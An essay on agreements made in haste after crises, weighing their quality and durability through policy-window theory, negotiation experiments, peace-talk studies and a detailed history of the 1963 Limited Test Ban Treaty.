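# Agreements Made in Haste After Crises: How Good They Are and How Long They Last

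## What haste, quality and durability mean here

American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 in less than two weeks, and it is still in force. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Most of the 1,456 nuclear tests that the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Tally* lists for the years after 1963 were underground.

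The treaty is a crisis agreement, meaning a treaty, political commitment or law that governments conclude because a recent shock has made agreement suddenly possible. The shock may be a war scare (for this treaty, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962), a financial crash, a reactor accident or a pandemic. Governments that had argued for years then settle within weeks. Critics complain of promises nobody can check, mistakes nobody repairs, and loopholes, or activities of the kind the agreement targets that its wording still allows. They tend to blame haste. But governments that distrust each other also write poor texts when they have plenty of time, so the claim that haste is to blame has to be argued for, using clearly defined terms.

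### Why a shock makes agreement possible

States are normally slow to reach agreement. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995), a survey of research on the rules that states set up for particular problems, found it not uncommon for two decades or more to pass before the parties agree on terms. Its examples include Antarctica and the northern fur seal.

The best-known account of how a shock speeds up political change comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, in his 1984 study of US federal policymaking. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it, attention to a problem, workable solutions and the willingness of people in power to act develop separately, and major change needs all three to come together. Kingdon called the short period when they do a window of opportunity. After a crisis, this is the period in which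 governments will accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

A crisis draws governments' attention to a problem and makes them more willing to act on it. Ministers can follow only a fraction of the problems in front of them, and a disaster moves one to the top, especially when it confirms a worry they already had. Fear then shifts public opinion at home, and the officials and lobbies who have blocked a change for years find it harder to keep blocking it. Governments likewise become more willing to compromise with each other. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency met to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, Hungary's delegate regretted that states had needed a major accident to reach a consensus, then praised their experts for setting aside "minor and even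 major differences" once the situation demanded it.

A shock cannot produce a solution. In Kingdon's account, proposals go through years of what he called softening, in which specialists ask whether an idea would work, whether its cost is tolerable and whether elected politicians would vote for it. Proposals are often scaled back in the process. Attention fades long before anyone could do this from scratch, so the proposals that succeed are mostly those that advocates had already prepared while waiting for a suitable problem.

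Most policy windows close unused. Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons: the crisis passes, a key official leaves, no single proposal wins out, or the problem seems to have gone away. A treaty can make a problem seem to have gone away. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the 1963 treaty drained public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a different danger, that a badly managed agenda can let windows close "before viable solutions have enough evidence".

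Kingdon's scheme is better at describing events than at predicting them. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can turn its flexible metaphor into something precise enough to test, and in practice a window is much easier to date after it has shut. Shocks do not always help either. The outbreak of war in 1914 stopped talks on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard for six years, and the settlement of 1920 looked nothing like the proposals of 1914. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the test-ban talks then under way collapsed. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, adds that a crisis may affect an existing agreement differently from a new one. Many observers think, for example, that a sharp fall in fur seal numbers in the 1980s helped persuade the United States not to extend the fur seal treaty.

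### Calendar speed and preparation

An agreement is hasty here if little time passed between the start of the final negotiation and the finished text, taking into account how much preparation came before. The time measured depends on the start and end dates used. For the 1963 test ban treaty, Kimball and Boese count 10 days of bargaining and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 12, while ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, counts 21 days from the first meeting to the signatures. ADST attributes the short talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation by the three governments.

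The Chernobyl conventions are a clearer example because nobody had already spent a decade working on them. One obliges a state to warn others of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border, and the other sets the terms for requesting and giving help. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the IAEA's governing board called for a drafting group on 21 May. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reports that experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

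The conventions became binding law six months after the explosion, but the experts were turning existing guidance into obligations. The IAEA's published volume on the conventions contains working drafts of both and two sets of agency guidelines, one on mutual help in an emergency and the other on which events to report and what information to exchange across borders. That was less preparation than the test ban had, but much more than none. Four weeks spent on a subject with no drafts, shared vocabulary or earlier bargaining would be haste in the full sense, even though the talks would take just as long.

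### Quality

Quality is how well the text does its job. It has four properties, and a text can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is how much of the troublesome activity the rules apply to. A test ban that omits underground explosions has poor coverage of nuclear testing, even if it deals well with other tests.

An agreement is clear if each party can tell from the wording what it has to do. Levy and colleagues contrast a timetable of tariff cuts for one industry, which leaves little to argue about, with a general norm of reducing trade barriers subject to conditions, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has complied.

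Verifiability is whether the parties can check on each other. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, describe several ways to do this. A central body may inspect on a regular schedule, as the IAEA does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; private parties may bring complaints; states may watch each other with satellites and seismometers; or each state may report on itself. Self-reporting, which the Chernobyl notification convention relies on, is the weakest because a state that breaks the rules can also lie in its reports. Some activities are also harder to check than others, since a ship can dump waste at sea unnoticed but nobody can hide a ballistic missile test.

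Incentives to comply are a party's reasons to keep an agreement after signing it. For example, under the investment treaty between the United States and El Salvador, an investor from one country can take the other's government to an arbitration panel, so a government that breaches the treaty may have to pay compensation.

Negotiators can trade these properties against each other. The JFK Library explains that the negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. They gave up coverage in exchange for a treaty they could verify. Whether a gap like that counts as a drafting failure or a reasonable trade depends on what the negotiators got in return.

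### Durability

Durability also has parts that come apart: whether the text stays in force, whether the parties obey it, and whether it keeps its effect.

Being in force is a fairly undemanding legal standard. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a treaty can be in force but moribund in practice. The notification convention of 1986 is in force and has 136 parties, but those facts alone don't show that it works in practice.

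Levy and colleagues judge obedience by conduct. They look for three signs: clear violations are rare, the parties harmed protest by appealing to the rules, and the violators do not deny that the rules exist. They call a regime "dead letter" when it has written rules but no shared expectation that anyone will follow them. The many truces of the war in Bosnia, for example, had explicit rules that had little effect.

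States can obey a treaty that has no legal force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear test, but it has never entered into force because nine key states have not ratified it. According to the Arms Control Association's tally, no state that signed the treaty has tested since then. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, but they never signed. How long this can last is uncertain. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any new test could set off an arms race.

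Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because the answer depends on which outcome one considers. The 1963 treaty cut radioactive fallout, its main purpose, but according to Kimball and Boese it did not impede American and Soviet weapons development at all.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

If hasty agreements scored worse than slow ones on all these properties, the gap would reflect both any damage haste did and differences in the situations that led governments to hurry or take their time. Governments write hasty agreements after war scares and crashes, when the stakes are high and the parties may trust each other very little. Distrust alone can produce narrow scope and weak inspection. Laboratory studies can impose a deadline and hold the rest constant, but they cannot reproduce a nuclear stand-off.

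Scoring agreements by compliance does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Koremenos and Raustiala point out that states often negotiate "shallow" treaties, which are easy to obey because they require only what states would have done anyway. A slowly negotiated agreement that changed nothing would then score higher than a hasty one that changed a great deal but was breached a few times.

Comparisons of quality also leave out crises that produced no agreement, because there is no text to score. For many crisis agreements, the realistic alternative was no agreement rather than a better one. Helfer notes that overly onerous terms may stop states from agreeing at all.

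Slow negotiation can also produce weak agreements. Helfer cites the tendency of treaty talks to drift toward the lowest common denominator, the terms that the most stubborn or cautious government will accept. This happens at any speed. Levy and colleagues call the first international responses to ozone depletion and to pollution in the Mediterranean and the Baltic "grossly inadequate". Because first agreements are often weak, a weak one made after a crisis is poor evidence that haste was to blame.

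### The attribution test

The attribution test avoids these problems by examining one flaw at a time, with four questions about where it came from.

1. Was the text fast relative to its preparation?
2. Did the flaw come from lack of time or from disagreement?
3. Would more months plausibly have removed it?
4. Compared with what alternative is it a flaw?

The question about preparation covers drafts, expert studies and earlier rounds of talks. If there were many of these, a short final negotiation explains little about the agreement's quality or durability.

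Lack of time and disagreement leave different signs. Drafters who run out of time leave contradictory articles, undefined terms, and gaps that no delegation defended and all are happy to close later. The signs of disagreement are rival proposals in the record, positions that governments already held before the crisis, and resistance to attempts to repair the text. A flaw can have both causes, because a deadline may leave unresolved a dispute that longer talks would have settled.

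Whether more months of talks would have produced a better agreement is therefore a separate question. Some disagreements ease as knowledge accumulates. The parties to the ozone, Mediterranean and Baltic agreements, for example, strengthened their rules as they learned more about the damage. Other disagreements outlast everyone who took part in the talks. Delay also has a drawback, because each extra month takes the talks further from the shock that made them possible. Any answer is a judgement about something that did not happen, and the best check on it is what the same governments did later, when they had time.

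How good an agreement looks depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with, as the test ban shows. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the treaty as a sign of a deeper failure to get a comprehensive ban, and faults it for making underground tests routine. But the treaty is a success compared with continued testing in the open air.

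The 1986 notification convention is a short example of how the test applies. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities whose accidents can trigger the duty to warn: reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport of fuel and waste, radioisotopes in medicine and industry, and radioactive power sources in space objects. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents, so a state whose weapons accident contaminated a neighbour would have no duty under the convention to tell that neighbour.

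The convention was written quickly, though drafts and guidelines already existed. Lack of time probably did not cause its gap on weapons. The delegates had not simply overlooked the question of scope, since the chairman of the experts sent the IAEA's board a set of proposals on it that the group had considered while discussing Article 1. A clause that makes other reports voluntary also reads like a compromise. More months would probably not have helped. Governments keep their weapons secret in calm years too, and by the following spring the situation that, in the Hungarian delegate's account, had demanded compromise from the experts would probably have felt less pressing. The gap is a loophole compared with a convention that included weapons, but the convention was plainly a gain over early 1986, when the IAEA had guidelines on reporting accidents and no worldwide treaty obliged anyone to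 follow them.

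## What time pressure does to negotiations

Mediators set deadlines because they expect a fixed date to make stubborn parties more practical. Psychologists and economists have tested this on volunteers in laboratories, with mixed results. Pinfari (2010), in *Time to Agree*, tested it on 68 real negotiations over disputed territory. In those negotiations, deadlines were better at producing agreements than at making them last, although the evidence on how long agreements lasted is weaker than it first appears.

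### Deadlines in the laboratory

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*. Negotiators under high time pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to agree than those under low pressure. Time pressure changed people's strategies more when the deadline was close and the negotiation simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible. It also increased cooperation less when people had an incentive to perform well. Talks after a war scare or a crash are usually complicated, with hard opponents and a lot at stake, so they look more like the conditions in which time pressure helped least.

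Short deadlines harmed negotiations in an experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015. Each pair played two department heads dividing a salary budget. Both students first took a 50-question general-knowledge quiz. The experimenters then told them which of the two had done better, and that in the past the better performer had received 14,000 of 21,000 points and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points, so the old amounts no longer added up to the total. The students bargained anonymously by on-screen chat and could make offers in any order. Points were worth money, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing from the bargaining.

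Four of the 89 pairs who had ten minutes failed to agree (4.5%), compared with 22 of the 70 pairs who had 90 seconds (31%) and 38% of a further group who had 45 seconds. The hurried pairs who agreed were less likely to split the money equally, but the better performer's average share was almost the same, at 60% against 59%.

The students with 90 seconds had time to bargain, exchanging about five offers per pair, against eleven or twelve for pairs with ten minutes. Opening demands were about equally far apart in both groups, and the pairs that settled conceded about as much. The 90-second pairs had less time to close the same gap, and half of their agreements came in the last five seconds. The deadline seems to have hurt most where the opening demands were furthest apart, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

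These results conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analysis averages over many kinds of bargaining, and it shows the benefit shrinking as talks get harder. Talks in the Bilkent experiment were hard because each student had a respectable argument about fairness. The better performer could point to the old two-to-one split, and the other could point to equality. Under time pressure, people may well accept a little less money, but it is harder to persuade them within 90 seconds that their idea of fairness is wrong.

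*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes an experiment based on the game of chicken, in which both sides do worst if neither gives way. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but the effect depended on whether they had to answer to constituents. Diplomats almost always have to, so the more encouraging laboratory results may not apply to them.

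### Narrower attention

Deadlines can also change how people think. According to the psychological research that Pinfari reviews, people under time pressure use information more superficially, give more weight to bad news and cope less well with ambiguity. They tend to stick to one strategy, and their judgements become less accurate. If this holds for people drafting a treaty, they will concentrate on the immediate dispute and think less about how the articles fit together or what the text leaves out. The attribution test treats omissions and articles that fit together badly as signs of too little time.

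Some of the laboratory evidence exaggerates the problem. Pinfari describes an experiment by Carnevale and Lawler with 96 students at the University of Iowa, in which the hurried negotiators had five minutes to reach a deal while a tape recorder announced the remaining time every minute. They exchanged less information and tried out fewer possible deals than the others. International conferences usually last days or weeks, whereas five minutes leaves even calm negotiators little time to try out deals. The result may therefore reflect the lack of time more than any change in thinking.

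### Sixty-eight peace negotiations

Pinfari started from 61 territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005, each with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. In 24 of them he found at least one serious attempt to negotiate. By his definition, an attempt began with a specific proposal and ended when the parties signed or rejected it. He included failed talks, because a deadline can make a party walk out as well as sign. He excluded ceasefires that one side declared alone and routine ceasefire renewals.

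He compared the talks using fuzzy-set analysis, which suits a moderate number of complicated cases. The method is used to find combinations of circumstances that regularly go with an outcome, and more than one combination can lead to the same outcome. A regression, by contrast, estimates how much each factor adds on average. In fuzzy-set analysis, the researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 according to how fully it belongs to a category, such as "talks under time pressure" or "durable agreements". A case's score for a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of them.

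The main result is a consistency score, which measures how reliably the outcome accompanies a combination of conditions. The analyst takes the smaller of each case's scores on the combination and the outcome, adds these up, and divides by the total of the combination scores. For example, on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, the 1997 truce scores 0.6 for low time pressure and 1 for durability, while the 1990 ceasefire scores 1 and 0.4. If these were the only cases, the consistency of "low pressure goes with durability" would be (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 1), or about 0.63. Pinfari generally wanted 0.8 or more.

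The study scored two kinds of deadline. Practical deadlines are events that the negotiators cannot easily move, such as an election, the expiry of a ceasefire or a symbolic anniversary. Artificial deadlines are ones that somebody creates, such as an announced target date, a summit in a third country, or a linked deal elsewhere that makes the present chance look temporary. The study also scored each agreement's breadth and durability. Breadth measures how much of the dispute the agreement settles, from nothing through a bare ceasefire to a comprehensive peace. Durability depends mainly on whether violence resumed. An agreement scored 1 if neither side repudiated it and fighting did not resume within five years, and 0 if it failed within the first year.

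The table gives the combinations that went with each outcome. In a stalemate, both sides are suffering and neither expects to win. Decision-making is complicated when many factions or institutions can block a deal.

| Outcome | Conditions that occurred together | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement | High time pressure, stalemate | 0.79 |
| Broad agreement | Low time pressure, strong outside intervention | 0.77 |
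| Broad agreement | Low-intensity conflict, weak outside intervention | 0.71 |
| Durable agreement | Stalemate, complicated decision-making | 0.85 |
| Durable agreement | Low-intensity conflict, complicated decision-making | 0.82 |
| Durable agreement | Low time pressure, low-intensity conflict | 0.80 |
| Durable agreement | Low-intensity conflict, weak outside intervention | 0.76 |

One route to a broad agreement includes high time pressure, and another includes low time pressure. Time pressure is a factor in only one route to a durable agreement, where it is low. Pinfari concludes that deadlines can help or hurt the breadth of a settlement but tend to reduce its durability.

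The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the table supports. The two most consistent routes to durability do not involve time pressure. The route that does, low pressure in a low-intensity conflict, covers about 36% of the durable outcome, but less than 2% is covered by that route alone. The analysis also tested for conditions that go with durable agreements and did not test separately for those that go with short-lived ones, so the absence of high pressure from the list does not show that it makes agreements fail.

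Pinfari's results for complicated talks are mixed. Among the 43 negotiations that occurred during a stalemate, when a deal was most plausible, two of the best combinations of conditions for durability had neither kind of deadline. One also had a long list of disputed issues and small cultural differences (consistency 1.0), and the other had complicated decision-making and large cultural differences (0.98). But when he reduced the model to its simplest form, the time variables dropped out. Among the 20 negotiations in intense conflicts with strong outside intervention, artificial deadlines were part of a combination that led to durable agreements (0.94). He warns against making too much of so few cases, but intense conflicts with outside intervention are closer to the usual setting of a crisis agreement than low-intensity ones are.

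The scoring of deadlines could also put a negotiation in the high-pressure group solely because it took place at a summit in a third country, as 39 of the 68 did. Only 15 involved systematic use of target dates. Two governments that spent years preparing and then met for a week in Geneva could therefore count as under high pressure without being hasty in the sense used here.

The cases are not independent either, since eight of the 68 come from Bougainville. Studying the effects of deadlines also raises the same problem as comparing hasty and slow agreements, because Pinfari acknowledges that time pressure seems more likely when the parties are unwilling to compromise and have little chance of agreeing.

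### Dayton and Camp David

Two American-led summits show when a deadline can work. The Dayton talks of November 1995 ended the war in Bosnia. The Camp David talks of July 2000, between Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, ended without an agreement. At both, the mediators kept the press out, presented the summit as the last chance, and imposed a time limit after first denying there was one.

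At Dayton, the negotiators had narrowed their disputes before the time pressure peaked. Croatia and Serbia settled the status of Eastern Slavonia, a border region, by the tenth day of the three-week summit. By the seventeenth day, the negotiators had finished five of the treaty's eleven annexes and made good progress on several others. The main question left at the end was how to divide Bosnia's territory between its two halves, including the disputed town of Brčko. The mediators set two deadlines that passed without a deal, and the delegations ignored a request to pack their bags because they saw it was a bluff. The last deadline worked, partly because the Americans had called a press conference to announce the result.

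At Camp David, almost everything was still unresolved on the last day, including Jerusalem, borders and refugees. President Clinton had to leave for a summit in Japan after about a week, and his team used his departure as a deadline. Barak and Arafat packed, but they unpacked after Clinton postponed his departure and eventually left. Pinfari points out that Clinton was under more time pressure than either party, since his presidency was ending and an election campaign was about to start. A mediator who needs a deal by a certain date cannot easily threaten to walk away.

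Attention also narrowed at Dayton, but only in some delegations. The Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, proposed three different ways to settle Brčko within about an hour on the final morning. The Bosnian government's delegation, which was negotiating over the survival of its state, coped much worse. Its prime minister, Haris Silajdžić, stormed out when a territorial swap he had arranged fell through, and after that the others consulted the Bosnians mostly to confirm decisions already made. Pinfari attributes the difference to how clear each side's aims were. The leaders of Serbia and Croatia knew what they wanted, and their countries' existence was not in question.

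The parties finally settled the Brčko dispute by agreeing to refer it to an arbitrator. The deadline led them to sign an agreement with a deferred term, a point that parties leave to a later text or body so that they can adopt the main text.

The comparison is a limited test of time pressure because both Dayton and Camp David had plenty of it. The summits also differed in what came before them. NATO air strikes in the summer of 1995 had convinced the Serbs that they could not win, and nothing similar had happened to either side before Camp David. Pinfari accepts that this difference alone could explain the results, though he thinks the mediators' methods helped. The safest lesson is that a deadline works better when the list of disputes is short and the parties already accept the outline of a deal.

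### Bougainville and Casamance

The other pair of cases comes from long separatist conflicts in which mediators or rebels took their time. Bougainville's rebels had fought the government of Papua New Guinea since the late 1980s, and several truces had failed. In 1997 New Zealand offered to host talks. Bougainvilleans told its officials that earlier meetings had failed because the island's rival groups had too little time to settle their own differences. In July, more than 70 leaders from these groups met at a New Zealand army base without a time limit and agreed on a common position. They negotiated with the government only after that, and in October the two sides signed the Burnham Truce.

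The separatist movement in Casamance, a region of southern Senegal, was so divided that its factions sometimes killed each other's members. In May 2004 most of the factions met and agreed on conditions for peace, and in December the movement signed an accord with the government. The lack of a deadline gave the rebels time to agree among themselves. Having time to reach internal agreement is a plausible reason why slow talks might produce durable agreements, and it would also apply to any government whose ministries, parliament and industries have to accept a deal.

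The two cases can only illustrate this reason, because both had low time pressure and Pinfari scored both agreements as durable, which leaves no hurried case for comparison. Each conflict also had other reasons to end. Papua New Guinea's government had just lost an election after a scandal over hiring mercenaries, and it was increasingly clear that nobody could win the war. In Casamance the fighting had been dying down since about 2000, although a former intermediary complained in 2008 that the peace process was going backwards.

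The rest of Bougainville's record is mixed. The 1990 ceasefire, negotiated without a deadline, did not last. The Lincoln Agreement of January 1998 scored above the halfway mark on both kinds of deadline and received the highest possible score for durability, even though the parties missed both dates it set for the next steps.

### Outside pressure and strong terms

Parties under time pressure are often also under pressure from outsiders to sign. Researchers on ceasefires have studied outside pressure separately and asked whether good terms can make up for it. Werner and Yuen (2005) explain in *Making and Keeping Peace* that even if two enemies both want peace, each may be tempted to cheat or afraid of being cheated. They agree that a strong agreement helps by deterring cheating, improving monitoring or rewarding cooperation, but they find that ceasefires reached under pressure from third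 parties are more likely to collapse.

*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) reports that some studies find outside pressure shortens peace and others find no effect. It argues that pressure to stop fighting leaves at least one side unhappy with the political settlement. A crisis might have a similar effect if governments want to reopen the bargain once their fear fades. In that case, extra weeks of drafting would not help much, because the problem would be the parties' reasons for signing.

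Strong monitoring can offset some of the effects of time pressure. After wars between states, peace is significantly more likely to last where peacekeepers are present, even after accounting for where they tend to be sent. Peacekeepers make surprise attacks harder, reduce uncertainty about each side's intentions and stop small incidents from growing. A NATO-led force backed the Dayton agreement, which the Americans pushed through. Bougainville's unhurried truce had more than 200 unarmed monitors from five countries within about two months. Both settlements held, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pace of the talks from that of the peacekeepers and monitors.

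### How often treaties fail anyway

Peace deals are an imperfect stand-in for treaties on pollution, finance or technology. They are often between a government and rebels, and their success is measured by whether fighting resumes, which is a poor guide to whether a text has gaps. No comparable study of negotiating speed exists for treaties in general, but there is evidence on how often treaties work.

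*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their 2022 *PNAS* review, written with colleagues, of 224 quantitative studies. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended results. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. The review linked the worst results, including worse human rights practices and more child labour, to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Governments spent ten years drafting that convention, so haste does not explain its results.

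These findings are averages over treaties that researchers happened to study, and some of the missing effects may be due to weak research. Even so, they set a low baseline for judging hurried environmental treaties, because environmental treaties usually have no measurable effect.

Among the design choices the review tested, only enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was linked to better results outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link, so a treaty will not necessarily change behaviour just because the parties can check on each other. Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest an explanation similar to the drift toward the lowest common denominator that Helfer describes, and a longer negotiation would give that drift more time to happen.

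The studies also found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman see this as a sign that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow. If they are right, part of a treaty's benefit comes early, and governments that spend extra years improving the text delay that benefit.

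## Leaving out the hard part: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The 1963 test ban brought its main benefit almost at once. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, it entered into force in October, and none of the three has tested a nuclear weapon in the open air since. Underground tests stayed lawful because the three governments still disagreed about them after nearly five years of argument. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, but they did not leave out underground tests for lack of time.

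### Five years of argument about inspectors

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. They studied air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

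President Eisenhower found the report encouraging enough to offer a one-year halt to testing, and treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. They soon stalled on the points the scientists had left open. Soviet negotiators wanted the host country to staff most of the posts on its territory and to have an effective veto over inspections. The Americans and British would not accept a ban unless inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

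Bad data made the quarrel worse. In January 1959 American officials announced that their latest underground tests had shown that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the new figures. It was right to doubt them, because US Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

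American opponents of a ban also worked out how a government might cheat. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, proposed setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity, so that much less of its energy would reach the surrounding rock. In theory this trick, known as decoupling, could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. A panel of scientists doubted that it was practical, since hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, but they could not fault the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to check about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year to have more than a negligible chance of catching one of a series of small tests, a figure based on the mistaken earthquake counts. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

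From 1960 the two sides haggled over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit sites in the Soviet Union. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to check one in five of the unexplained tremors above a certain size.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy would have settled for 5) | 2 or 3 |
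| July 1963 | The principle of inspection, with no number | None |

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager for a treaty but did not close this gap. In December Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Kennedy accepting inspections in principle. He said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would accept two to four. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. When the talks resumed in January 1963, the Soviet side would not accept more than three. James Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the test ban, recalled in ADST's interviews that the Americans tried to discuss what inspectors would be free to do on each visit, because a few thorough inspections might have satisfied the Senate. The Soviet diplomats refused to discuss it.

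Khrushchev objected to having foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, however few. He told the British ambassador that Western scientists who favoured inspections were part of a plan to plant spies, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. He had some reason to be suspicious. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who was passing military secrets to the West.

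On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban covering only the atmosphere, space and water. When the American envoy Averell Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham met him in Moscow on 15 July, they first asked for a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev withdrew every offer he had made on inspections. That settled the treaty's scope on the first day. The negotiators spent much of the remaining time on other issues, including a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, which the Western side put off, and the conditions on which a party could withdraw. The Americans wanted the withdrawal article to mention nuclear explosions, with China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused, and they settled on "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject. Nobody in Moscow was working on underground tests.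 A member of the American delegation told Kimball and Boese that the Americans telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew and none of them answered.

### Why only underground tests needed inspectors

Governments can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air from far outside the country. Wind carries radioactive particles across borders, and distant instruments pick up the sound. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors registered the first explosion almost immediately. Tests in space were harder to detect, and the US government planned satellites to look for them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered officers arguing that the Soviets might test behind the moon. None of these methods required anyone to enter the Soviet Union.

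A well-contained underground nuclear explosion leaves its radioactive material in the rock, so the main signal that reaches other countries is a tremor. With the instruments of the time, analysts often could not tell whether a small tremor came from a bomb or an earthquake, and the only way to be sure was to send people to the site. A ban on underground tests therefore depended on inspectors, unlike a ban on other kinds of tests.

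The treaty applies the same logic to underground tests. According to the JFK Library, it permits them only if no radioactive debris falls outside the testing country's borders. Other countries could measure such fallout for themselves.

### A gap older than the crisis

Western governments had offered to leave out underground tests well before the missile crisis. John McCone, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for it in January 1959. Secretary of State Dulles replied that the proposal would let the Soviets break off the talks and leave the Americans with the blame. Three months later Eisenhower made much the same offer. He proposed banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres and extending the ban once the parties had solved the problem of control. Khrushchev rejected it and insisted on a complete ban.

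Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests on 3 September 1961, days after the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing. Khrushchev rejected the proposal within a week. In November the Soviet government proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but coupled it with an indefinite, uninspected halt to underground tests. The Americans and British refused.

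Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted the text in the summer of 1962, along with a comprehensive treaty. They went through five drafts with the British before showing the limited treaty to the Defense Department. On 27 August the two governments presented both texts and invited the Soviet Union to choose, but it chose neither. Almost eleven months passed before Harriman took the limited draft to Moscow. Goodby says that the Soviets then accepted it "with very minor changes". He is describing his own work, and the changes to the withdrawal article were not trivial, but the scope was exactly what he had drafted.

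The missile crisis therefore did not produce the idea for the treaty or most of its wording. It may have helped persuade Khrushchev to agree, though eight months passed between the crisis and his speech in East Berlin. Private letters, Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, and the Soviet Union's worsening quarrel with China also played a part. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese, who were preparing their first nuclear test.

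### Did the treaty push testing underground?

Kimball and Boese write that the treaty merely drove nuclear testing underground. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly counts, given in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, seem at first to support this. They list 2,048 explosions up to September 1996. (The Arms Control Association's slightly higher figure includes tests after that year.) After 1963 there were 1,446 explosions, of which 1,377 were underground. The other 69 were French or Chinese tests in the atmosphere.

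The table shows how the two superpowers' tests were divided in selected years. The open-air columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US open-air | US underground | Soviet open-air | Soviet underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |
| 1978 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 31 |

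The United States moved its nuclear testing underground before the treaty. Its underground tests peaked at 57 in 1962 and barely changed between 1963 and 1964. Counting tests of all kinds, it averaged about 36 a year from 1955 to 1958 and about 24 a year from 1964 until its last test in 1992.

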